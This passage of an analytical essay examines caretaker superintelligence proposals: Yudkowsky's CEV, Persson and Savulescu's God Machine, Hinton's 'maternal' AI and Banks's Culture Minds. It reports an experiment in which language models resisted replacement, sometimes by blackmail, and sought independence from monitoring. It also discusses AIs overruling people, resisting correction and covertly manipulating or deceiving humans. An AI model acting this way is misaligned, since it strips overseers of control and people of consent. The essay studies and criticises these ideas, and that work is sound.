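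A small minority could also cause trouble, depending on how the AI settles disagreements. Bostrom suggested a kind of parliament in which representatives of people's extrapolated wishes bargain with each other, and if they fail to reach a deal, someone chosen at random becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed a flaw. Suppose 99 percent of people would create a heaven worth +1 to everyone, and 1 percent sincerely want a hell for everyone else, worth −100. For an ordinary person, the expected value of the lottery is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. That is worse than nothing, so the 99 percent would rationally hand the future to the 1 percent in return for a promise not to build hell.

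Yudkowsky accepted the point in 2023 and added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. The flaw is easy to fix by starting the bargaining somewhere else. It is still worrying because an AI working as designed, following a procedure that sounded fair, would have given everything to the worst people involved.

### Other aims for a sovereign

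Because people might want terrible things, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses a sovereign that ignores their wishes and does what is morally right. The programmers would not need to know what is right, because the AI would be better at finding out. But there may be no moral facts to find, and if there are, people might not like what morality requires. For example, if the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might turn everyone into whatever material feels pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom also considers a milder version, in which the AI does what humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would prefer, but only if it is morally permissible. This would rule out torture and still let people be somewhat selfish.

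Both versions need the AI to understand what "right" means. The objection on Arbital is that a programmer can't simply give a machine the word and has to supply a question it can compute. Yudkowsky thinks that people who try to specify this question end up describing extrapolated volition again. This claim depends on his view of what morality is, which many philosophers would reject.

Goertzel thought extrapolation was the weak part. In a 2010 blog post, he proposed "coherent aggregated volition", in which the AI would start from people's current goals and beliefs and look for a consistent set that stays close to them. This takes much less guesswork about imaginary future people, and people today would be more likely to recognize the result as theirs. But it would also preserve more of their moral mistakes, just as aggregating the ancient Greeks' values might have left the world still organized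 around glorious deaths in battle.

### Three people and a spring

One advantage of CEV, according to Yudkowsky, is that humanity never hands its destiny to "an external god". In a post to the SL4 mailing list, he wrote that the collective volition makes the AI's decisions, rather than being something outside the AI that it tries to satisfy. If that is right, a person who obeys CEV is only obeying humanity's better judgment, and it would be odd to call this paternalism.

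Rosa, Tom and Idris jointly own a spring. None of them knows that the water contains enough arsenic to make a regular drinker ill within ten years.

| | Wants now | Would want after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | To keep drinking from it, as her family always has | Nobody poisoned; the place left as it is |
| Tom | To seal it and build a garage there | Nobody poisoned; a garage |
| Idris | To sell it to a bottling company to pay for his daughter's education | Nobody poisoned; the money, from any source |

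Their present wishes conflict completely. Their extrapolated wishes agree about the arsenic, and Idris no longer needs the sale, but Rosa and Tom still disagree about the garage. An AI following CEV would prevent the poisoning and leave them to argue about the rest.

If Rosa would stop drinking as soon as she saw a laboratory report, her case is like that of Fred and the diamond. The AI does what she already wants, so "paternalism" seems like the wrong word, though showing her the report would have been enough.

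Now suppose Rosa reads the report, understands it, and says that she is 78 and will go on drinking from her family's spring. The AI predicts that she would change her mind after many more years of reflection, so it seals the spring. This interferes with her choice for her own good and without her consent, since only the Rosa that the AI imagined has agreed to it.

Yudkowsky would agree if the AI were human. When one human is helping another, he writes, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter. He exempts AIs from this rule because humans are bad at predicting what others would come to want and too fond of running other people's lives. Those are good reasons to trust the AI's prediction about Rosa more than a neighbor's. But they don't explain why her refusal should count for less, since she still disagrees now even if the AI is right that she will agree in 2060.

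A better reply he could give is that CEV is supposed to extrapolate people as they would wish, and many people would wish to make some of their own mistakes. If Rosa is one of them, the AI should leave her spring alone. This would probably make CEV much less bossy than it first sounds. But the AI still works out whether she is one of them, and she cannot appeal.

The improved Rosa might also be a poor judge of the real one's life. A commenter on Arbital raised an objection from the philosopher David Sobel, that a perfected self might find its original so limited that it would recommend death for the original. The commenter suggested improving people only in ways they could achieve with enough time and resources. This would help, but it would also limit the moral growth the AI could discover, and that growth was one of the main attractions of CEV.

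The AI follows humanity's volition rather than Rosa's, so even if her extrapolated self might still want to drink the water, a strong enough consensus among everyone else could overrule it. Yudkowsky answers the charge of a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority" by asking whether people are sure they don't want one, at least when the majority is 95 percent and somebody needs rescuing. That may be a defense of paternalism, but he concedes that Rosa could be subjected to it.

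The AI could avoid this unpleasantness by secretly filtering the water underground. Rosa would go on drinking, and nobody would stop her from doing anything. This is an excellent solution if all she wanted was to drink from the spring, but it deceives her if she cared that nobody had tampered with it. Yudkowsky thinks that if the AI argued with people, or even displayed its reasoning, they would stop working out their own philosophies, so he wants a CEV that will "shut up and help". He has a point about the philosophy, but asking people is the easiest way to avoid paternalism, and a silent AI can't do it.

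The claim therefore holds when the distance is short and fails when someone has heard the explanation and still says no. It isn't relevant if Tom's children also drink from the spring, because the AI can then seal the spring to protect them, whatever Rosa thinks about her own health.

### The God Machine

In 2012, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu introduced an imagined sovereign called the "God Machine", a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, rape or torture, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea, without their noticing. It ignores petty theft. Persson and Savulescu regard interference with freedom as bad in itself, so the machine may interfere only to prevent something worse. They defend the idea against its critics in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and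 Reason* (2016).

They present it as a thought experiment to test whether most people's horror at the idea has any rational basis, and they don't expect anyone to build it. The machine is less than a full caretaker, since it protects people from each other but provides them with nothing. It is still a useful test because it doesn't favor any way of living, so anything wrong with it must also be wrong with even the narrowest version of benevolent control.

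The bioethicist John Harris gave his main reason for disliking such schemes before the machine was proposed. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argues that people who cannot choose evil cannot choose good either, and that "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He borrows a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

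Persson and Savulescu reply with an argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose you decide to do the right thing, for good reasons, and a device in your brain would have intervened only if you had been about to decide otherwise. Since the device did nothing, you deliberated exactly as you would have without it, and you seem to deserve just as much praise. On this view, the God Machine would take no virtue away from the great majority of people, who never come close to murdering anyone.

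This seems right about what people would deserve, but they could no longer tell who deserved it. Under the God Machine, a man who had been furious with someone and then calmed down could not know whether he had controlled his temper or the machine had altered it. He would have this doubt even if the machine had never intervened in his mind.

In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) argues that people lose something even if the machine never actually stops them from doing anything. Suppose a government secretly cancels the passport of someone who never tries to travel. Or suppose a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case life becomes unbearable, and the machine swaps them for sugar pills. She dies naturally without ever reaching for them. Harris thinks both people have lost a freedom that mattered to them, although neither ever found out.

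The sugar pill example is unfair to the God Machine, since the killings on its list are of people who do not consent. The passport example is better and shows that the two sides are partly arguing about different things. Persson and Savulescu say that someone who happily stays in a room, not knowing that the door is locked, stays there freely, while Harris says that this person is not free to leave. Both claims are true, and the machine's defenders can admit that it takes something away. They more or less do so in the 2012 paper. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their argument that the law already forbids serious crime, that the machine only makes it impossible, and that "If this is a loss", the absence of victims outweighs it.

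To resist that, Harris needs the freedom to do wrong to be very valuable, and he is not very clear about why it would be. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* finds him inconsistent, because he sometimes ties its value to autonomy and sometimes to virtue. He also says that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from tax evasion, and they quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who asks why anyone should need to know good and evil if the lesson requires a child to be tortured. Ivan has the better argument, because it is very hard to tell a victim that the crime had to remain possible for the sake of the criminal's character.

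Harris makes a stronger point when he asks who would regulate the machine. A machine that could think for itself might decide it had new duties. He imagines it concluding that bodily pleasures lead people into temptation, and arranging for all future children to be born blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. That would be a failure of benevolence, but the question of who would regulate the machine remains even if it never changes its mind.

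Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review the machine and decide borderline cases. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, would be on a permanent list of forbidden acts, and others would be on a permanent list of allowed ones. But people who think abortion is the killing of an innocent person would want it forbidden, while many others would want it allowed, and whoever drew up the lists would settle the matter for good. If members of the assembly were about to remove something from either list, the machine would interfere. Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but point out that democracy is fallible, since German voters helped bring Hitler to power in 1933.

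They do not say how the machine would interfere with the assembly, but its usual method is to change people's minds without their noticing. A legislator who had intended to vote for a change could vote against it and believe that the debate had persuaded them.

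## Hinton's proposal for AI with maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks people should build a superintelligence that looks after them as a mother looks after her baby. He has specified only its motive, which is to care about people more than it cares about itself, whereas Goertzel gave his AI nanny a list of rules and Yudkowsky described a procedure for working out what humanity wants.

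### What Hinton proposed

By the summer of 2025, Hinton saw no chance of stopping AI development. In *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, an interview on the One Decision podcast, he said the only hope was to work out how to make a benevolent superintelligence that did not want to get rid of people. He put the idea more memorably on August 12 in a speech at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas.

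In *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan reports that Hinton told the audience technology companies were trying to keep people "dominant" and AI "submissive". He thought this would fail because the AIs would be much smarter and would find ways around it. He expected any smart AI agent to adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He therefore argued that engineers should build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it would still care about people once it was more powerful than they were. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes him asking for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", and TechCentral.ie (2026) reports his reason, that you can fire an assistant but not your mother.

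He has repeated the proposal many times since. In December 2025, in TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he said that he had held the view for only a few months and had not read all the literature. In Toronto in April 2026 he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. By October he said that almost nobody was working on the problem and that humanity was finished if nobody solved it, as Fabbretti (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*. Hinton has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so the maternal AI is best understood as a plan in case it is developed anyway.

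His argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI will become much more intelligent than people, who will then be unable to make it obey.
2. The only example anyone has of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, who cares about it.
3. An AI that cared about people would not want to lose that care, even if it could rewrite its own code.
4. Engineers should therefore build AI that cares about people instead of AI that obeys them.

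Some people reject the argument's starting premise that superintelligence will arrive. BetaKit mentions Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute, who argued in late 2025 that computing might hit physical limits before it could power a superintelligence. If those limits only delay superintelligence, Hinton's argument still stands, and people have longer to work on making the superintelligence caring. Hinton's premises about mothers are more distinctive and have more serious problems.

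### Whether a baby controls its mother

As evidence that a baby controls its mother, Hinton says she can't bear the sound of crying, is strongly affected by hormones, and gets "lots of rewards for being nice to the baby". He says evolution put a huge amount of work into this.

A baby can only prompt its mother. When it cries, she decides whether it needs milk, sleep or a doctor. If a ten-month-old tries to swallow a battery, she takes it away and doesn't give it back, however much the baby screams. The baby gets what it wants when she agrees that it would be good for the baby, or when she is too tired to argue. Bengio and colleagues count adjusting or halting a system as part of controlling it, but a baby cannot stop its mother from having it vaccinated.

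In the Las Vegas speech, Hinton warned that AI might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. This comparison is more convincing than that of a mother and baby, which he used to illustrate people controlling AI. He came close to conceding this in September 2026, in an interview with the *Atlantic* that Ma (2026) describes in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Hinton said a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when it had to, but if it were so much smarter, "a lot of the time it just will take control away from us".

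Mothers and babies are also probably not the *only* model of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. Voters control generals and central bankers who know far more than they do about war and money. Hinton could fairly reply that the gap in intelligence is small in these cases. But voters manage that gap through budgets, elections and dismissals, which is the kind of control he says people will lose.

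Hinton's premise would be stronger if it were about care. A mother is a good example of a more intelligent being that reliably keeps a less intelligent one alive, and Hinton worries most about survival. This makes his proposal one for a caretaker AI in the full sense, since the AI would overrule people for their own good rather than leave them in charge.

### The limits of maternal care

Maternal care is more conditional than the metaphor suggests. It depends on neural and hormonal systems, which illuminem describes as turning adults who avoid infants into adults who find them irresistible. Those systems evolved because they helped mothers leave descendants, which is not quite the same as doing what is best for each baby.

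In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers worked out when the interests of a mother and her child conflict. A mother is equally related to all her children, so natural selection favors her giving one child something, such as another month of milk, as long as it helps that child more than it harms her other children. The child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so selection favors its demanding the milk as long as the harm to its full siblings is less than twice the benefit to itself. If the milk would raise this child's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and lower a future full sibling's by 15, selection favors the mother weaning the child and the child demanding more milk.

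An AI has no genes, so it would not have this conflict with the people in its care. But it would be caring for about eight billion people, and it would sometimes have to refuse one of them for the sake of the others.

The biology also suggests a more general worry, that an AI's care would follow whatever its training rewarded, just as evolved care follows whatever selection favored. Human mothers, for example, have sometimes abandoned newborns they could not feed. A company might reward an AI for comforting lonely customers because comforted customers keep paying, and the resulting AI might not want them to make friends.

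### Growing up

A human mother normally expects to lose most of her power over her child within about twenty years. This is partly because she teaches the child skills such as cooking and crossing the road, but the child would become roughly as strong and clever as she is even if she opposed it. People would not catch up with a superintelligence in this way, and it would probably get further ahead of them over time.

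Hinton seems to accept that humanity would never grow up. One of his slides in Toronto said that AI mothers should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". In the December interview, he compared humanity to a disabled child who will never be as smart as its mother, but whose mother still wants it to do as well as it can. This is a better comparison than the baby because it describes lifelong care. However, many parents in that position aim for as much independence as their child can manage. They spend years helping a son or daughter live in their own apartment or hold down a job, and a good parent lets them make some bad decisions.

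An AI might do the equivalent for humanity by handing back control of one area of life at a time, perhaps starting with schools and leaving weapons until last, and letting people make any mistakes that were not fatal. Yudkowsky hoped for something similar when he imagined people eventually taking over from CEV by voting. People might also raise their own intelligence until they were no longer like babies compared with the AI. Hinton has not spelled out any of this, and care doesn't guarantee it, since some loving mothers never let their children become independent. Without a path to independence, people would be closer to pets, which depend on their owners for life.

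### Whether the care would last

Hinton argues that an AI with maternal instincts would keep caring about people. It could change its code so that it no longer cared, but "it won't want to because it cares about us". He compares this to how most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off because they realize it would be very bad for the baby.

This reasoning holds for deliberate changes, because an AI that judges a change by what it cares about now will reject one that would make it care about something else. Unfortunately, it would also reject changes meant to correct a mistake in what it cares about. For example, an AI that cared about people's safety but not their choices would not want to start caring about their choices. The engineers would have to give the AI the right concerns before it was able to resist correction.

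Care could also fade without anyone deciding to remove it. WORLD's *AI is not your mom* argues that an AI may come to weigh its values differently as it keeps learning, and that selflessness "must be chosen, and chosen again and again". Hinton himself has become less confident. In Las Vegas, he said only that most AI mothers would want to keep the instinct. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would survive changes to its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). He is relying on the other AI mothers to restrain any that go rogue. This could work if the caring ones were stronger and noticed in time, but people could do little to affect the outcome.

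Even if an AI's care for people were stable, they might lose their influence over it. Hinton says that most mothers would not want to stop being annoyed by crying, but plenty of parents let a baby cry at night because they believe it will learn to sleep better. A caring AI might similarly conclude that complaints are a poor guide to people's welfare, and make itself less sensitive to complaints for people's own good. Crying is a baby's only means of control, so people who depended on an AI in the same way would lose influence over it even though it cared about them as much as before.

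### Whether anyone could train it

At Ai4, Hinton said it was not clear to him how to give AI maternal instincts technically. Computers lack the hormones that help make a human mother care. Hormones may matter to whether a machine could feel anything, but people mostly need a caretaker to behave well, and it isn't clear that this requires hormones.

Evolution's method of producing maternal care would be harder to replace than the chemicals it used. Over millions of generations, neglected babies died and left no descendants. Engineers cannot select caring AIs this way, because they would identify a neglectful one only after humanity had died. They can reward an AI for being nice to people, much as a mother's brain rewards her, but an AI rewarded whenever people stop complaining may learn to give them what they want even when it harms them.

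The metaphor also rests on a narrow view of women. TechCentral.ie calls it sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine. This criticism also affects the engineering. Engineers should look for something like a switch if mothers care automatically, but something more like an upbringing if parents, including fathers and adoptive parents, learn to care largely by doing the work.

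The mother in Hinton's proposal is also unusually selfless. Real mothers have jobs and friends and sometimes lose their tempers, and most people would worry about a woman who wanted nothing for herself. Hinton could refer to good parents instead of mothers with very little loss to his proposal, but he would then have to decide how much the AI parent may want for itself.

### Care with obedience, or without it

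Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN the day after Hinton's speech that the maternal model was "the wrong way to frame it". Li wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and says that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, or choose to, because a tool is powerful. Hinton would presumably answer that a superintelligence will not stay a tool. Li does not explain how people would keep their agency alongside a superintelligence, but she does identify that Hinton's proposal gives it up from the start. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred building collaborative relationships between humans and AI to instilling human values in AI.

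Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more favorable to the proposal. In a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn*, he called it "a simplified version" of his own "objective-driven AI". Engineers would hardwire such an AI to pursue only the objectives people gave it, within guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, but there would also be many simple rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives the example of not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

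The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggests, because his AI takes orders and Hinton's does not. Combining submission with empathy is attractive because empathy might stop the AI from carrying out a cruel order, and submission might let people correct an AI whose empathy had gone wrong. But when someone gives a cruel order, the AI must either comply like an obedient genie or refuse, which would make it at least partly the mother Hinton proposes.

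### An experiment on character and deference

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* examines a related conflict in real language models. The researchers used a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites answers to follow a written list of principles, and the developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. They wrote three constitutions:

- The Virtuous constitution, based on modern versions of Aristotle's ethics, asks for honesty, justice and the pursuit of excellence, along with autonomy and a sense of self-worth.
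- The Subordinate constitution, based on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave", asks for obedience to human authority, acceptance of an assigned function and care for humanity.
- The Generic constitution asks the model to be helpful and harmless.

Most of the tests used versions of Mistral-7B, a small model. The researchers asked whether it would endorse 779 statements in 13 categories, such as wanting power or independence from human monitoring. They also gave it a standard set of harmful requests, including some for help with weapons and cybercrime. Before this safety training, the model gave the risky answer to 64.7 percent of the statements and an unsafe response to 96 percent of the harmful requests.

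At every level of training, the Virtuous models gave significantly more risky answers about power and independence than the others, and the Subordinate models gave by far the fewest. On harmful requests, the Virtuous models were as safe as the Generic ones, and the Subordinate models were less safe than either. The researchers' explanation is that a model that complies with people against its own judgment is more likely to comply with bad people.

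This pattern appeared even when the safety training covered only ordinary harmful requests, such as how to steal a grandfather's wallet. Learning to refuse these in a virtuous way apparently also taught the models something about standing up for themselves. Giving a Generic model further Virtuous training made its answers about power and independence riskier. Further Subordinate training made those answers less risky, but it also made the model worse at refusing harmful requests.

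The researchers then tested larger models. In 50 scenarios, someone who seemed to have authority pressed the AI to give up things such as computing power or the freedom to act without approval. In another 240, the AI read in its staff email that its organization planned, for example, to replace it or restrict its tools. Virtuous versions of Qwen3.5-35B resisted significantly more than Subordinate ones in both tests, and a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters showed the same pattern in the email test.

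These results are good evidence of a trade-off, but "existential risk" overstates what the researchers measured. The email test counted both blackmail and asking the organization to reconsider as acting against its decision, though a conscientious employee would often ask an employer to reconsider. It is also not very surprising that a constitution praising autonomy produced models that sought autonomy.

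None of the three constitutions describes the maternal AI Hinton proposes, which would care about people without obeying them and would lack the Virtuous agent's concern for its own projects. The Subordinate constitution required both care for humanity and obedience, and its models were the easiest to misuse, which gives Hinton some support for separating care from obedience. A maternal AI might give up computing power that it wanted only for itself, which would make it look safer than the Virtuous models. But if it believed that people would come to harm without it, its care for them would give it a reason to resist being replaced.

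Hinton faces a further difficulty that most supporters of obedient AI do not. He believes that today's AI systems already have subjective experience, which many scientists dispute, and Fabbretti reports his view that it would be hypocritical to give beings more intelligent than humans fewer rights. Yet he wants engineers to design those beings to put themselves second, whereas human mothers who do so have usually had some choice.

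## The Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels

Hinton has said what an AI mother should want, but not what a lifetime in its care would be like. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a similar arrangement in much more detail. Between 1987 and 2012, he published nine novels, a novella and a few short stories set in a civilization called the Culture. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where its roughly thirty trillion people live.

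Some people building AI take the Culture novels seriously, and *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects their remarks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", and Elon Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist" of Banks's kind. Dario Amodei has written that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". If the Culture is the best picture anyone has of a caretaker that works, it matters how much its people decide.

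### A society without money or laws

In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) imagines that seven or eight humanoid species founded the Culture about nine thousand years ago, after their ships and space habitats broke away from governments and companies. Machines too simple to be conscious do all the necessary work, and there is no money. People live for 350 to 400 years. They can switch off pain, change sex over about a year, and release drugs into their own blood at will.

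Most people in the Culture live on Orbitals, ring-shaped worlds about three million kilometers across. Banks calculates that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with room for perhaps 50 billion people. Together they would hold 75 trillion people, more than twice the Culture's population, so the Minds can look after everyone with almost no effect on their other plans. Each Orbital has a Hub at its center, where an AI, often a Mind, manages transport, factories, repairs and communications. A large ship can carry millions of people, and its Mind controls it much as a brain controls a body.

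The Culture has manners instead of laws. If you behave badly, people stop talking to you, don't invite you to parties and publish sarcastic anonymous articles about you. The Culture offers a murderer treatment and assigns them a "slap-drone", a robot that follows them for life to prevent a second murder.

Persson and Savulescu's God Machine would change a potential murderer's mind before the first murder. The Culture's slap-drone arrives only after somebody has died, and it doesn't interfere with the murderer's mind. Minds can read people's thoughts, but they find the idea disgusting. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, mentions a ship that does it anyway, which the other Minds shun and call by an obscene nickname. This is reassuring about the Minds' characters, but it also means that only their social norms protect the mental privacy of thirty trillion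 people.

People's words and actions are less private than their thoughts. Norman writes in *The Culture of 'The Culture'* that the Minds can watch every part of every habitat at all times. Jacobs (2009) adds in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* that people can tell the Minds to stop listening, and that the Minds apparently do, at least for a while.

Anyone who dislikes all this can leave. They lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact, the branch that deals with other civilizations, makes sure they don't arrive in their new home with too great an advantage over the locals and may interfere later. They still have far more freedom than Goertzel's nanny or Yudkowsky's Sysop would allow, because nobody could leave either of those. But people can leave the Culture only because Banks put dozens of other spacefaring civilizations in the galaxy, whereas people would have nowhere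 else to go if a caretaker AI took charge of Earth.

### Why the Minds keep people

Banks writes that humans are unnecessary for running a starship and have a status aboard "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He says the same about independent drones, which are AIs roughly as intelligent as a person, so both have low status because they are of no use to the ship.

It isn't obvious why a Mind would want human company. In *Excession*, a drone needs less than two seconds to check all its systems, scan its surroundings and have an insightful conversation with itself. Minds are even faster, and in their spare time they invent universes with different laws of physics and play in them.

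Fetlińska finds several explanations in the novels. One, from *Look to Windward*, is that an AI inherits some of the character of the species that first built its kind. Some civilizations have tried to build "perfect" AIs without any such character, but these almost immediately Sublime, Banks's term for leaving the physical universe. Another is curiosity, as when a Mind in *Excession* says that it had a duty to get to know its passengers but soon became fascinated by them, and that Minds gossip with each other about how people's careers and relationships turned out. In his essay, Banks adds that the AIs who design new Minds make them want to live, and to experience and understand things.

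These are believable reasons for being fond of people, but an interest in people's stories is a slightly worrying basis for care, because someone who enjoys drama may not want everyone's life to be peaceful. In the same novel, a ship called the *Sleeper Service* feels guilty about encouraging a love affair that ended badly forty years earlier. When other Minds need its help in an emergency, it demands that they bring the man aboard to meet the woman again. She says she doesn't want to see him. "But I brought him all this way!" the ship's avatar cries. The ship sincerely wants her to be happy, but it had him brought aboard without first finding out whether she agreed.

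### What people can vote on

Any citizen can call a referendum on anything at any time. Everyone the result would affect, human or machine, gets one vote, so a Hub Mind on a full Orbital would have about one vote in 50 billion. It would usually also carry out the decision and monitor the results, while a few humans took turns as liaison officers.

The system works well on a local dispute that Norman retells from *Look to Windward*. A man named Bregan Latrey wants to build a cable car system across a wilderness. The Hub refuses to build it because the area was meant to be wild, but lends him design time and manufacturing capacity, and he finds volunteers. Opponents calling themselves the Preservationeers start undoing the work. The Orbital then holds a long series of votes, including votes on who should be allowed to vote, and Latrey wins on condition that he never does it anywhere else. The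 Hub lets him finish despite its disapproval, so people in the Culture have real power, at least in local disputes like this one.

People have less say on ships. Banks says the nature of a starship limits what its passengers can sensibly vote on, but even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when someone suggests a detour to watch a supernova.

The most important vote in the series was about whether to fight the Idirans, an expanding religious empire. Ships and habitats voted separately, and most chose a war that caused more than 850 billion casualties. The minority declared itself neutral and kept its ships and Orbitals. Many members of this "Peace faction" refused to rejoin after the war because the rest of the Culture would not renounce force. Few countries at war would let a province break away like this, and the split is the best evidence in Banks's essay that the Culture's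 people are more than dependents. But humans and Minds voted together. An Orbital's people could hardly have run it without its Hub, and Banks does not say what happened if they wanted peace and the Hub wanted war.

*Excession* makes the vote look less impressive. A group of Minds thinks it has a moral duty to restrain the Affront, a cruel and warlike species. It tricks the Affront into stealing Culture warships and trying to seize a mysterious object, which would give the Culture an excuse to attack. The *Sleeper Service* stops the stolen fleet with an enormous fleet of its own. Humans have little influence on these events. If the plan had worked, the Culture could have held a fair referendum on a war that a few Minds had arranged. The Culture relies on other Minds to stop such plots, but some of them might be plotting too.

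The residents of an Orbital do not necessarily choose who runs it, either. In *Look to Windward*, the Hub Mind, a veteran of the Idiran War, describes Minds as "close to gods, and on the far side". It decides to destroy itself, but first makes sure, as Jacobs notes, that its chosen successor will look after the Orbital. The billions of residents could presumably have called a referendum on the new Hub if they had known that the old one was being replaced.

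### How the Minds get Gurgeh to agree

The Minds rarely give people orders. When Diziet Sma, an agent in *Use of Weapons*, mentions her orders, her companion reminds her that the Culture has only "agreed-on courses of action". In *The Player of Games*, Banks shows how the Minds can get someone to agree.

Jernau Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, is bored and complains to a friend that "the individual is obsolete", because nobody can have a real effect on anything anymore. Then he cheats in a game to avoid losing to a girl, and a drone called Mawhrin-Skel blackmails him into joining a mission for Special Circumstances, Contact's secret service. He travels to the Empire of Azad, where a very complicated game decides people's rank, and plays it brilliantly. The emperor dies when Gurgeh's other drone companion, Flere-Imsaho, reflects a shot meant for Gurgeh, and the empire collapses.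 In the last chapter, Flere-Imsaho reveals that it has been narrating the book and that it was also Mawhrin-Skel. As Norman points out, this makes the whole story hard to trust.

Norman thinks Gurgeh is wrong about the individual, since people in the Culture are free to do almost anything except murder. But Gurgeh's complaint was that his actions didn't matter, even though he could do as he liked. They do matter when he brings down an empire, though only because Special Circumstances chose him for the job and lied to him about it.

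Gurgeh could have refused the mission and accepted the disgrace. The mission also ended a brutal regime and gave him something difficult to do, so a defender of the Minds could say he was better off. The Minds could still have asked him honestly, but presumably they expected him to refuse, or to play worse if he knew what the game was for. When someone understands you that well, you can make every decision yourself and still do exactly what they planned. Critics who worry about domination would object to the Minds having that power even if Special Circumstances had left Gurgeh alone.

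Amodei cites *The Player of Games* as a story in which the Culture's values win. The Minds who send Gurgeh to the contest share little of their authority, but Jacobs notes that partway through, Gurgeh realizes he is playing as the Culture, arranging his board with no hierarchy and with authority widely shared.

### Horza's complaint

Banks wrote the first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas*, largely from the viewpoint of Horza, a shape-changer who fights for the Idirans against the Culture. When a Culture agent asks him why, he answers, "You're ruled by your machines." He thinks the Culture is an evolutionary dead end and that the Idirans, despite all the people they kill, are on the side of "real life".

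In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Heath doubts that Horza's real objection is to machines. Heath thinks Horza wants a culture that takes something seriously, while the Culture treats everything as a joke, including its own warships, which have names like *What Are the Civilian Applications?*. Heath is probably right, because Horza sides with the Idirans, religious fanatics who believe their own species is superior. Horza is not an Idiran, so he can hardly be fighting for the right to govern himself.

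Heath also explains why the Culture would spread. Societies once needed a culture that helped them grow food, keep order and win wars. When machines do all of that, a culture no longer has to be useful and can succeed by being attractive, as a chain letter succeeds by getting people to copy it. Life in the Culture is fun, but Heath thinks hobbies cannot give it meaning, because people could stop and it would make no difference. People therefore get their sense of purpose from Contact, which tries to improve other civilizations, mainly by making them more like the Culture. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the aliens in *Star Trek* who forcibly absorb everyone they meet, though the Culture's methods are gentler.

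Banks says the opposite in his essay, writing that Contact helps other civilizations develop their own potential and avoids turning them into miniature Cultures. The novels partly support Heath, though. Contact secretly encouraged an egalitarian movement among the Chelgrians, a species with a strict caste system, and set off a civil war that killed billions. A character in *Use of Weapons* suspects the Culture believes machines should run every civilization, and adds, "Fewer people want that." A caretaker that is sure its care is good has a reason to extend it to people who haven't asked for it.

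Heath goes too far in saying that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself. Contact is a very small part of the Culture, and the average citizen rarely meets a Contact ship. Many citizens may be content to climb mountains and raise a child without a galactic mission to justify their lives.

### Utopia or dystopia

Jacobs quotes Banks telling CNN that the Culture was his "secular heaven" and that he would gladly live there. Banks thought most of the struggle in ordinary life was pointless and boring. In an email interview with Roberts (2014), he said "La Culture: c'est moi" and admitted that he probably endorsed the Culture's point of view too much.

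He also told Roberts that technology in the Culture is "absolutely at the command of the humans", by which he meant unthinking technology, not the Minds, who command it too. People therefore control the factories and trains, but nobody commands the Minds, and Banks thought that was how it should be. Asked about the Chelgrian war, he replied that nobody gets it right every time and that the Culture at least admits its mistake and adds it to the statistics that guide later interventions. Most governments do worse, but the Minds decide what to learn from the mistake without giving the Chelgrians a say.

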